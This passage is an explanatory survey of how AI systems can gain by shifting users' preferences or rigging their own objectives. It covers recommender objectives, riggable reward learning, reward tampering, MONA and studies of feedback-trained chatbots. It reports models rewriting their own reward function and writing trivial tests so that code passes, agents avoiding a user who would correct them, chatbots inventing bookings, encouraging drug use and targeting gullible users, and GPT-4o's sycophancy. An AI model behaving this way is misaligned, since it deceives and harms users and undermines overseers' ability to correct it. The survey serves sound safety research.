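Recommendation systems that learn to maximise clicks over time come close to the real-time objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. The final objective is even more dangerous, because using it repeats the diner's mistake of relying on the approval of whoever is left at the end. With only one step, exposure scores 100 by the preferences Bob ends up with and doing nothing scores 10, so the highest-scoring choice is to change him immediately.

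Optimising for Bob's initial preferences protects him only if he is not yet a conspiracy theorist when the system starts. If he already is one, the best policy under this objective is to keep him one, and to make him one again if he recovers. Relearning his preferences periodically may not help, because the altered Bob will say that he wants to stay as he is.

Optimising initial preferences can also lead a system to change those preferences. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he becomes one he will hate it. An AI assistant that optimises his initial preferences should push him into poetry and keep him there, although by then he values each step as a poet at −10. The natural-shift objective has the same flaw. Without the assistant, Derek would never have tried poetry and would still have the ambition, so his life is still scored by an ambition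 he has lost. Optimising his final preferences gives the oddest result. The assistant should push him into poetry and stop just before the end, so that he has his ambition again and looks back on it all with approval.

The privileged objective works if the designer picks the right preferences, but picking them was the original problem. If the designer picks Derek's ambition, this objective will also make him miserable.

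The two remaining objectives, constrained and unanimous, leave both Bob and Derek alone, but they avoid harm mainly by doing very little. The constrained objective rules out every change in preferences that the system causes, including those people seek from a tutor or therapist. The unanimous objective allows influence only if every possible self would accept it. Kanwal and Tran expect it to recommend inaction in most real situations. Carroll and colleagues, who proposed it, accept that it may be too cautious and suggest that if no action passes the test, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

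### Why changing the horizon does not remove the incentive

Looking only one step ahead protects the original Bob, but it doesn't prevent influence that brings an immediate reward and does damage later. Clickbait, another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, works this way. Suppose a reader who trusts a site gets a reward of 6 from an ordinary article and 10 from clickbait. After one piece of clickbait she stops trusting the site, and from then on she gets 2 from an ordinary article and nothing from clickbait.

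A system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait, because 10 is more than 6. Over ten steps the reader then gets 10 + 9 × 2 = 28, when ordinary articles would have given her 60. A system that plans all ten steps does better. It serves nine ordinary articles and saves the clickbait for the last step, for a total of 64. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. (The initial and natural-shift objectives also fail this reader. Both score every step by the trusting reader's tastes, so they count ten pieces of clickbait as 100, when she gets 10 from the first and nothing from the rest.)

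Lengthening the horizon therefore has at least three effects. It brings more kinds of influence within reach, since a system that plans five steps ahead can't discover a way of changing someone's tastes that takes fifty. It also gives the system longer to make up for the initial losses from influencing someone, which is why exposing Bob yields a net gain from the third step. Both of these effects create incentives to influence people. The third effect removes some such incentives, because the system can now account for delayed drawbacks, such as the reader's loss of trust.

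A designer might choose an intermediate horizon. Planning two steps ahead would leave Bob alone and spare the reader, but only because of the rewards chosen for these examples. If Bob's first exposure had a reward of −50 instead of −100, two steps of exposure would earn 50 in total and doing nothing would earn 20. The system would then need a horizon of one step to leave Bob alone and at least two to spare the reader. Carroll and colleagues also study the real-time objective in simple cases with two sets of preferences and an irreversible change. They prove that if the person's long-run average reward can be higher after the change than without it, a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to cause the change.

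It can also be hard to tell what horizon a system really has. The population-based training described earlier often produced steering, even though each learner maximised only its immediate reward.

### What a larger model leaves open

An earlier section largely accepted the objection that a reflexive problem is an ordinary one with a larger model, for systems whose response is predictable. Here too, we can include Bob's state of mind in the state of the environment, and the model will then correctly predict that one exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist.

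The designer still has to assign a number to each step, and the right number depends on which of Bob's two sets of preferences is used. Using whichever preferences he holds at the time gives the real-time objective, with all its faults. Carroll and colleagues prove that any objective that scores whole histories can be turned into an ordinary decision process with a larger state, which records everything that has happened so far, and the whole score given at the end. All eight objectives can take this form, but somebody has to choose between them first, and predicting how preferences will change does not settle whose preferences should count.

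The structure of the problem can't settle the choice of objective either. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She rates the nudges at −100 while she is tired, but at +100 once she has energy. These numbers are the same as in Bob's case, so any rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike. Yet many people who would want the system to leave Bob alone would want it to nudge Diana.

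This argument shows that two tables of rewards leave out something important, but a richer description might include it. If Diana hired the trainer to push her when she was tired, that fact would justify the nudges, and a larger model could include it. Carroll and colleagues concede that the example depends partly on an incomplete description, but they reply that in practice designers will rarely be able to collect every relevant fact of this kind. That seems right for a system that serves millions of people. Even a designer who had the facts would have to decide how much each mattered.

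A defender of the real-time objective might say instead that Bob's ratings are wrong, and that he should rate the first exposure at −10,000 if becoming a conspiracy theorist is so terrible for him. But then the altered Bob could raise his ratings in return, and neither version of Bob would have a reason to stop.

### Simulated recommender systems

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, asked whether a designer could predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences before deploying it. They trained a model on records of what earlier systems had shown users and what the users had chosen. The model estimates each user's current preferences from that history, predicts the next choice, adds it to the history, and repeats. A designer can then run the model with the new recommender to forecast what users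 will come to want.

The method was tested on simulated users whose preferences moved along a single line according to a known rule. Its forecasts were almost as good as those of a model that had the true rule. A recommender trained to maximise engagement over a long period drove users' preferences to one spot. A myopic recommender did the same to a lesser degree. Under a random recommender, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

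The researchers treat the drift under the random recommender as the natural course of a user's preferences, and measure how far another recommender departs from it. They compare the value of the items the user chose under the user's actual preferences with their value under the preferences the user would have developed naturally. If the items are worth 9 under the actual preferences and 4 under the natural ones, the departure is 5. By this measure, the long-term recommender did 35 percent worse than the myopic one, and the myopic one did 40 percent worse than a recommender with a penalty for such departures. The last comparison is not very informative by itself, because the penalised recommender was trained to do well on this kind of measure. But it does show that a recommender can still generate engagement under such a penalty.

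As in the news-site simulation described earlier, the researchers built the users' susceptibility into the experiment, so the results do not show how strongly real recommenders affect people. The forecasts also assume that the analyst knows how preferences lead to choices. Finally, they have to extrapolate to histories that no earlier system produced, which is safer if the records come from many different systems.

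### Evidence from real users

Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how often recommenders shift preferences in undesirable ways. Experiments have measured related effects, however. Kanwal and Tran cite one on 689,003 Facebook users, in which changing what people saw in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed in their posts. In another, researchers randomly chose people to deactivate their Facebook accounts before the 2018 American elections. Those who left followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being.

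In experiments, language models have changed people's opinions. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) reports that people who wrote with help from a model that favoured one side of a policy question moved towards that side. Short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

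These studies make it plausible that a system could change what people want, but none of them observed the whole loop. The feed experiment measured emotions, which may pass quickly. The deactivation study compared having Facebook with not having it, so it can't separate the effect of the ranking algorithm from that of friends' posts or time spent online. The conversations about conspiracy theories changed beliefs, and may have helped people reach the views they would have held with better information. Showing the loop would take an experiment that randomly assigned people to different recommenders for months and then measured their preferences outside the site.

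### Limiting influence

If some influence is unavoidable and no objective handles it well, a designer could limit how much influence a system may have. Kanwal and Tran propose such a limit, which they call bounded influence. It compares the preferences a person is expected to have under the system with those expected under some baseline. At each step, the gap between the two must not exceed a maximum, and the total gap across all steps must stay within a separate fixed limit.

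Suppose a user's preference for short clips over long films is 3 on a scale from 0 to 10, and would stay at 3 under the baseline. A new recommender would raise it to 4, 5, 6 and 7 over four weeks. The gaps from the baseline are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which add up to 10. A limit of 8 on the total would rule out the recommender, and so would a limit of 3 on the gap in any one week.

The proposal needs some changes. Kanwal and Tran intend the maximum gap to limit the speed of change, but their definition limits only the distance from the baseline. With a maximum of 3, a recommender could move the user from 3 to 6 in a single week. The measure also compares only averages, so if a recommender were equally likely to move a user up or down by 3, the expected change would be zero and it would use none of the permitted gap.

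The measured change in a user's preferences depends on the baseline, and no baseline is neutral. Suppose the user's taste for clips would be 3 with no recommender, 4 with a random one and 7 with the existing system. A new system that keeps it at 7 then differs from these baselines by 4, 3 and 0 respectively. The existing system is the easiest baseline to observe, but it is a poor one if designers reset the baseline with each release. Ten releases that each move the user's taste by half a point in the same direction would all pass a test that allowed one point, but together they would move it by five.

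A baseline with no system has the opposite problem. Kanwal and Tran point out that it protects whatever would have happened anyway, including addiction, and that helping an addict may require a large change in what they want. They suggest that the right baseline depends on the setting. For an educational system, it might be a human tutor, who is supposed to change pupils. This is sensible, but somebody must first decide how much change is good for a pupil, and the limit might have seemed to avoid that kind of judgement.

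They combine the limit on influence with other requirements, including that people should endorse the outcome by the preferences they hold at the end. Alone, this requirement would have the same weakness as the final objective, since the altered Bob endorses everything. The limit stops a system from changing people's preferences to gain their approval.

Holding people close to their past preferences can also do harm. Tomašev and colleagues model users whose circumstances keep changing and whose values need to keep up. Each user has an assistant that learns their values with a delay and pulls them back towards what it has learned. If we ignore friends' influence and random changes, and circumstances move steadily at speed v, their equations imply that the user's values settle at a constant distance behind:

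lag = v × (1 + α/λ) / w,

where w is how fast the user learns from experience, α is how strongly the assistant pulls, and λ is how fast it updates its picture of the user. With v = 1 and w = 0.25, a user without an assistant is 4 units behind. An assistant with α = 0.1 and λ = 0.1 doubles the lag to 8. If it updates five times as fast, the lag is only 4.8.

The model assumes that assistants pull people towards their past values, so it is not evidence that real assistants do. It may also make fast updating look safer than it is, because the modelled assistant gains nothing from changing its user's values in any particular direction. Its estimate of those values can be out of date, but not skewed in its own favour. If an assistant could score higher on its objective by changing its user's values, it would update its estimate to match and then serve preferences it had created.

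## Learning an objective without steering what is learned

An assistant that learns its objective from people can steer itself towards an easier objective without changing anyone's values, because choosing whom to ask may be enough. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn an objective while acting on it. In its running example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as a goal. The banker objective is easier to satisfy, so a child who adopts it scores 10, while one who adopts the doctor objective scores 1.

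If both parents would give the same answer, asking either one reveals a fact that the child can't change. But suppose the child knows that the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor. Asking the mother leads to a score of 10 and asking the father to a score of 1, so a child who wants a high score asks the mother. The child learns nothing from her answer, because it already knew what she would say, and it has chosen a goal by choosing whom to ask.

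### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

A learning process is riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change, on average, which objective it will end up with, and unriggable otherwise. The process is uninfluenceable if the objective depends only on facts about the world that the agent cannot affect, so its actions determine only how much it finds out.

Formally, let h be a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and let P(R | h) be the probability that the process gives to objective R after that history. Let μ be a possible world, which here specifies how each parent would answer. The process is uninfluenceable if there is a fixed rule P(R | μ) such that

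P(R | h) = sum over μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

The history then matters only as evidence about which world the agent is in. The process is unriggable if the expected objective,

sum over h of P(h | π) × (average of the objectives R, weighted by P(R | h)),

is the same for every policy π, whatever has happened so far. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable ones are influenceable.

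| What the child believes about the parents | Expected objective after asking the mother | Expected objective after asking the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Uninfluenceable |
| Each answer is a separate coin toss | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Unriggable but influenceable |
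| The mother says banker, the father says doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

The coin-toss case is influenceable because no fixed rule assigning objectives to worlds can fit what the child learns in the world where the mother would say banker and the father doctor. A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain of the banker objective while this world is still possible, so the rule would have to assign it the banker objective. A child who hears "doctor" from the father becomes equally certain of the doctor objective, so the rule would also have to assign the same world the doctor objective.

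A chess example shows why an agent can still cheat when the process is unriggable. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is then supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse its objective without changing which side it will play. Either way, it has an even chance of ending up wanting white to win, so the reversal leaves the expected objective unchanged. But an agent that reverses its objective always wants its opponent to win, which is easy to achieve by losing on purpose. If it would win half its games by trying to win and could lose 99 percent by trying to lose, the reversal raises its expected score from 0.5 to 0.99.

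Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has the same expected objectives as some uninfluenceable process, provided the set of possible worlds is large enough. This offers limited reassurance, because the matching process may involve objectives that nobody proposed. In the coin-toss case, when both parents would say banker, their construction assigns the child an objective of 1.5 times the banker objective minus 0.5 times the doctor objective.

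### Accepting a loss by every objective

A riggable learner may choose something that is worse by every objective it might adopt. Suppose that asking the mother loses 1 point, and that the choice of parent makes no other difference to how well the child's future turns out by either objective.

| | By the banker objective | By the doctor objective |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

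Asking the father scores 1 point higher in both columns. The child still asks the mother, because asking her leads to the banker objective and a score of 9, while asking the father leads to the doctor objective and a score of 1.

According to Armstrong and colleagues, an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a guaranteed loss of this kind. Conversely, they prove that for any riggable process, one can make the best policy accept such a loss by changing only which objectives the answers lead to.

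### The grid-world experiment

Armstrong and colleagues then modelled the example as a small grid. Money is one square north of the agent's starting point, a stethoscope is one square south, the father is one square west, and the mother is two squares east. The money is worth 10 under the banker objective, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor objective, and every move reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that has asked neither parent gives each objective a weight of one half.

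The researchers compared two agents, training each 1,000 times in every setting. The standard agent adopts the first answer it receives. The counterfactual agent pursues the objective it would have learned by following a fixed default policy of walking straight to the mother. The researchers calculated the true scores by treating the mother's answer as correct.

| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Its score by its own reckoning | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
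|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent has learned what the mother will say, but the banker objective counts in full only after the agent hears her answer. It therefore wastes four moves getting the answer, which is a loss by both objectives. In the second row, the agent avoids learning because the money counts for half of 10 as long as it asks nobody, and a parent's answer would reduce that to zero.

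The third row depends heavily on the assumption that the mother is right. If the father's answer were correct, the standard agent would score 5.2 and the counterfactual agent only 2.25. The experiment is good evidence that counterfactual learning prevents the agent from choosing its own objective, but someone still has to choose a default policy that reveals the right objective.

### Learning from hypothetical feedback

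The counterfactual method works for any learning process. If we tell an agent to maximise whatever reward somebody writes down and puts in an envelope within the next hour, the agent can write the note itself. We can instead tell it to maximise the reward that somebody would have written if we had never switched it on. A note the agent writes itself is then no evidence of what that reward is.

This is difficult because the agent has to predict feedback that nobody gave. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) explain that it can learn to do this if the causes of the feedback are stable and learnable, and work the same way in the actual world as under the default policy. They add that the agent may ignore a real correction that nobody would have made under the default policy. For example, if an agent finds a new way of working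 that disturbs the neighbours, it may ignore its user's objection because the default policy would not have disturbed anyone.

Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. The designers of an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle a great deal in advance. This is a serious drawback, because people most need to correct a system when it does something they did not foresee.

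Another way to make learning uninfluenceable is to treat the intended objective as a hidden fact and feedback as evidence about it. An agent that knows it has tampered with some feedback then has no reason to believe that feedback. But the agent never observes the intended objective, so it can't learn from experience how feedback depends on that objective. The designer has to specify the relationship, and if the specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as noise. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent trying to learn more about its objective might do so in undesirable ways, such as forcibly interrogating its user.

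### Judging plans by the present objective

An agent can also avoid steering its objective by judging all its plans by its current objective. If θₜ is the objective at time t and sₜ is the state of the world, an ordinary agent at time k maximises the sum of R(sₜ; θₜ) over future times. An agent that plans by its current objective instead maximises the sum of R(sₜ; θₖ). Changing the objective then can't raise the agent's score by changing how future states are scored.

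Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that carries rocks and diamonds to a goal area. Its user wants diamonds, but the initial objective rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the objective. The agent can also change the objective by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary agent changes the objective to reward both rocks and diamonds, and collects everything.

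An agent that plans by its present objective may avoid the user if it foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour. Suppose it can collect either two rocks, worth 2 in total by the present objective, or one diamond, worth −1. If the agent foresees that a correction will make it collect the diamond, it expects −1 with the correction and 2 without it, so it avoids the user. An agent designed to plan as if it would always pursue rocks expects 2 either way, so it has no reason to avoid the user. The user corrects it on the way, and it collects the diamond.

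An agent that ignores future changes to its objective therefore lets people correct it, but it cannot prepare for those changes. It might spend a week piling up rocks and then, when its objective changes, spend the next week clearing them away. It also has no reason to seek out a user who could correct it. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the methods, so that the agent learns its objective by an uninfluenceable process but ignores possible changes to that process when it plans. It can then prepare for what it may learn, and people can still replace the process if it goes wrong.

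Both designs rely on two causal assumptions. The objective must affect the world only through the agent's own actions, and the agent's reward must depend on the state of the world, not on which objective is in force later. The first assumption fails if other people can inspect the objective, because the agent might change its objective to convince them that it will cooperate. In the design where the agent foresees its own changes, the objective must also carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might provoke a correction just to see how the user reacts.

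### Leaving out effects that run through preferences

A third approach removes one causal route from the objective. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, apply it to what they call delicate parts of the world, which are hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's preferences. A path-specific objective counts all the effects of an action except those that run through the delicate part.

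In the simplest example, an agent is fetching an ice cream. The long route earns a reward of 1 because the ice cream melts. The short route would earn 10, but someone is standing in the way, and the agent could push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them. The path-specific objective scores every plan as if the person stayed in the way, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long route. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short route, because it can still respond to changes that it had no incentive to cause.

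The designer must decide what the delicate part would have done without the agent's influence. Freezing it at its present value gives a form of present-objective planning, and predicting it under a default policy gives counterfactual learning. These remedies therefore differ mainly in their baseline. Two of Carroll and colleagues' eight objectives, initial and natural-shift, use much the same baselines. The case of Derek, whose ambition to be a poet would make him miserable, shows a risk with both.

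To calculate the score, the designer needs a causal diagram that separates the delicate part from everything else. The score also depends on what would happen if the agent took a new action but people's preferences developed as if it had taken the default one, a combination that never occurs. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt note that experiments can't identify such effects over more than one step. A simulator or further assumptions about the causes involved can supply them.

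Removing the incentive to change preferences does not stop them from changing. The researchers tried the method on the simulated news site described earlier, where showing readers a topic increased their interest in it. Over 100 runs, readers' interests still drifted, but more slowly than under ordinary training and with little loss of accuracy. They also drifted when the site chose articles at random. Context swapping, the earlier remedy, slowed the drift at first but led to more of it later. A path-specific objective is therefore safe only if the unintended side effects are harmless. It doesn't make an agent resist correction, but it also doesn't reward a tutor for getting a pupil interested in a subject.

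### Tests on trained models

Most of these arguments concern agents that optimise perfectly, but there is some evidence that trained language models can also interfere with their own objectives. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some models went on to rewrite their own reward function, which nobody had trained them to do. They did so in under 1 percent of trials, but neither retraining them not to game the tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour. According to the review, however, such a series of tasks may not arise naturally.

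In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) gave a model a more direct way to choose the standard its work was judged by. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, which also credits the test-writing step with the later reward for the code, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its code then scored well in training and badly on separate, high-quality tests.

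The proposed method, MONA, gives each step credit only for its own reward, which can include an overseer's approval based on how useful the step looks for what comes next. With the same rewards as before, the model scored lower in training but did better on the separate tests. The result held across ten runs of each method. However, the researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve it, so the experiment is stronger evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens.

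MONA doesn't need a causal model of the feedback, but the approval must not depend on the action's actual outcome. In another task, the researchers based approval on how well a frozen copy of the model did after each step, and the agent learned to exploit the copy. The method also gives up good strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. And it doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as code that recognises the test inputs and returns memorised answers.

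Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested planning by the present objective more directly in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. They built agents that check surprising experiences before learning from them. The agent simulates the same amount of further training with and without the new experience, then scores both resulting policies by its present estimate of reward. It discards the experience if the policy trained with it scores lower.

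In one task, the agent is supposed to push a box upwards, but a faulty square gives 5 points and collecting them repeatedly moves the box down. Ordinary agents learned to collect the points. Across four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs each, agents with the check performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. The check made training on the robot tasks take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. The simulated training had to be long enough to change the agent's behaviour. Checking after every training step was unreliable, because by the time the agent's behaviour changed, its reward estimate already favoured the exploit.

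The check accounts for only part of this success. When the researchers removed it and froze the estimate of reward after initial training, agents still matched those trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. Both versions depended on initial data that contained no examples of the exploit. In the box task, an agent without this data learned to cheat, as an ordinary agent did. Opryshko and colleagues also warn that a bad initial estimate can persist, because the agent may reject the experiences that would correct it.

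An agent that learns soundly from answers can still be misled by whoever chooses the questions. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested this on simulated shoppers with fixed preferences. A language model asked each shopper one question, and a separate recommender, which had no information about which product was sponsored, chose between two products. In one case, the question was whether comfort or battery life mattered more, although both pairs of headphones had the same battery score. A shopper who cared most about comfort answered "comfort", but so did a shopper who cared most about a quality the question left out. The recommender chose the same headphones for both, which was wrong for the second shopper.

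Across 40 cases, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40 percent of the time after neutral questions and 70 percent of the time after questions that deliberately left out the rival's main strength. All 12 of the extra choices were worse for the simulated shopper. A recommender that updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule was misled to about the same extent, so uninfluenceable learning would not have solved the problem. But the model generated such questions only when Li explicitly told it to. When Li told it only that the platform would benefit from selling the sponsored product, the recommendations did not change.

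## Language models trained on their users and their own output

Training that rewards whatever people approve of can teach a language model to mislead them, even if nobody instructs it to. Companies that run chatbots collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from their users and can train the next version on them. They also train new models on text from the web, some of which earlier models wrote. A language model can affect its successors through the people who rate it and the text it produces.

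### Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) built the first of these loops with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and in most settings a second copy of Llama rated its answers from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model to answer more like the first group and less like the second, then began the next round with the updated model.

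| Setting | Situation | What raises the rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user is tempted by something harmful, such as theft or drugs | Encouragement | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | No mention of the failure | To claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of booking |
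| Advice | The user is unsure about a risky step, such as skipping medication | The user takes the step and enjoys it | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | The user asks a loaded political question | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Before this training, the model behaved well in almost every conversation, although it sometimes gave bad advice in the third setting and tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. One simulated user, a chef who had given up heroin after an overdose, asked whether to take some before a food critic's visit, and the trained model told him that a small hit was a great idea.

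In this experiment, optimising customer ratings changed what they measured. A high rating for a booking assistant usually indicates that the customer has a booking, but it stopped indicating this once the model had learned to please customers by inventing bookings. Williams and colleagues call this behaviour feedback gaming. They distinguish it from deeper manipulation that changes what users want, which is the concern behind influence incentives.

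### When few users are susceptible

Many people who discuss their problems with a chatbot would rate honest advice above flattery, so the researchers made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that they gave high ratings to harmful encouragement. The model saw a short profile of each user. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the rest normally.

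In one pair of conversations, a restaurant owner named Mateo admits that his temper is hurting his staff and his marriage. The model offers to help him find the causes of his anger when his profile describes him as open to feedback about it, but when the profile describes him as believing the chatbot is infallible, the model tells him that his staff are incompetent and his wife should be more submissive.

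Some made-up ratings show why training leads to this result.

| | Honest advice | Encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Gameable users (2 percent) | 4 | 9 |
| Other users (98 percent) | 8 | 3 |

A model that can't tell the users apart gets its highest average rating, 7.92, by giving everyone honest advice. A model that can tell them apart can raise the average to 8.02 by encouraging only the gameable users. The gain is tiny, but no other policy has a higher average.

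The model can also learn to target gameable users from a cue unrelated to gullibility. In a follow-up test where half the users were gameable, the gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned harmful behaviour faster than when the profiles described people as gullible, perhaps because that description had made it more careful. When all users had identical profiles and opening messages, the model had to identify the gameable ones from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with others.

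Standard tests missed most of this. The table gives average scores on two tests of sycophancy (the tendency to flatter or agree with the user when this isn't warranted) and one of toxic language. Higher scores are worse.

| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback on work | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
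| Therapy, 2 percent gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, all gameable, safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The model that targeted 2 percent of users scored no worse than the original, probably because the test questions lacked the cues that set off its harmful behaviour. Adding safety examples to the training data gave the best test scores but did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when such examples made up 75 percent of the data.

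The researchers also tried using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the deception changed from inventing bookings to discouraging people from making them. For example, the model told a film lover that reading subtitles at a festival would be tiring. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the work, Carroll compares the process to whack-a-mole because the ratings still reward manipulation after each fix.

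The experiment shows what training on ratings can teach a model, but not how often this happens with real users. The booking tool failed every time, and in the advice setting the harmful choice always led to a good experience. Real customers would eventually discover the missing reservation, though perhaps too late to change their rating. Williams and colleagues argue that their conclusion requires only a small minority of real users to give such ratings. That seems plausible, but the model must also meet enough of these users to learn from them, and be able to recognise them. In a less serious setting with real people, Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training on human approval can lead models to mislead the people who grade their answers to factual and coding questions.

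### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI added a signal of this kind when it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company scores answers during training on qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, then combines the weighted scores. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

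A small change in how reward signals are weighted can change which answer training favours. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If user ratings have weight w and the main signal has the rest, the candid answer scores 8 − 3w overall and the flattering one 6 + 3w, so training favours the flattering answer once w exceeds one-third. OpenAI gives a similar explanation, saying that the changes in the update together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

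Before release, the update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test (a comparison with the existing version) seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy, which OpenAI had no specific test for. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' doubts and released the model.

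The favourable A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked, because such tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that has learned to win approval by flattering people will tend to score well on a test that measures approval.

The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

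This account doesn't establish that the ratings caused the problem, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and it says only that each change may have contributed. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and says OpenAI will give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Doing so might catch advice that people later regret, but as with any longer horizon, it could also reward slower ways of influencing them.

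### Where sycophancy comes from

Sycophancy can also appear before developers train a model on preferences. They usually begin with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model then learns to imitate good answers to instructions. Preference training comes later and makes the model more likely to give the answers that people or other models preferred.

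Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested saved copies of three open models from each of these stages. The table gives the average percentage of sycophantic responses across the three models. (For two of them, the final version also had a further stage of training on tasks with answers that can be checked.)

| Type of sycophancy | Pre-training | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Final model |
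|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer when the user objects | 68 | 55 | 52 | 52 |
| Agreeing with the user's stated opinion | 72 | 85 | 89 | 93 |
| Protecting the user's self-image when giving advice | 47 | 78 | 79 | 78 |

The largest increase in sycophancy came between pre-training and the end of fine-tuning. Preference training raised it in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One model, OLMo 3, agreed with users' opinions much more often in its final version, but most of that increase came after preference training.

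*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the disagreement about where sycophancy begins. Whether a user's claim changes a model's answer depends on both how strongly the claim influences the model and how strongly the model favoured its answer beforehand. Suppose a model gives its answer twice the probability of the alternative, and a user's claim triples the odds of the alternative. The alternative is then ahead by 3 to 2, so the model switches. If further training makes the model's original answer ten times as probable as the alternative, the same claim leaves that answer ahead by 10 to 3. The model looks less sycophantic, although the claim affects it just as strongly.

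They measured the two behaviours separately in 13 versions of models from five families and found different origins. Models deferred to a claim in the question even before any fine-tuning, and they deferred more when the claim came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable source. Giving up an answer when the user merely objected was largely absent before fine-tuning but appeared in every version with further training.

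This seems to contradict the first row of the table, where models gave up correct answers most often after pre-training alone, but the objections were different. Yao and colleagues used an objection that gave no reason or alternative, while Yang and colleagues used a series that escalated to arguments and citations. A model that changes its answer after reading an apparent citation may be deferring to a source rather than yielding to social pressure.

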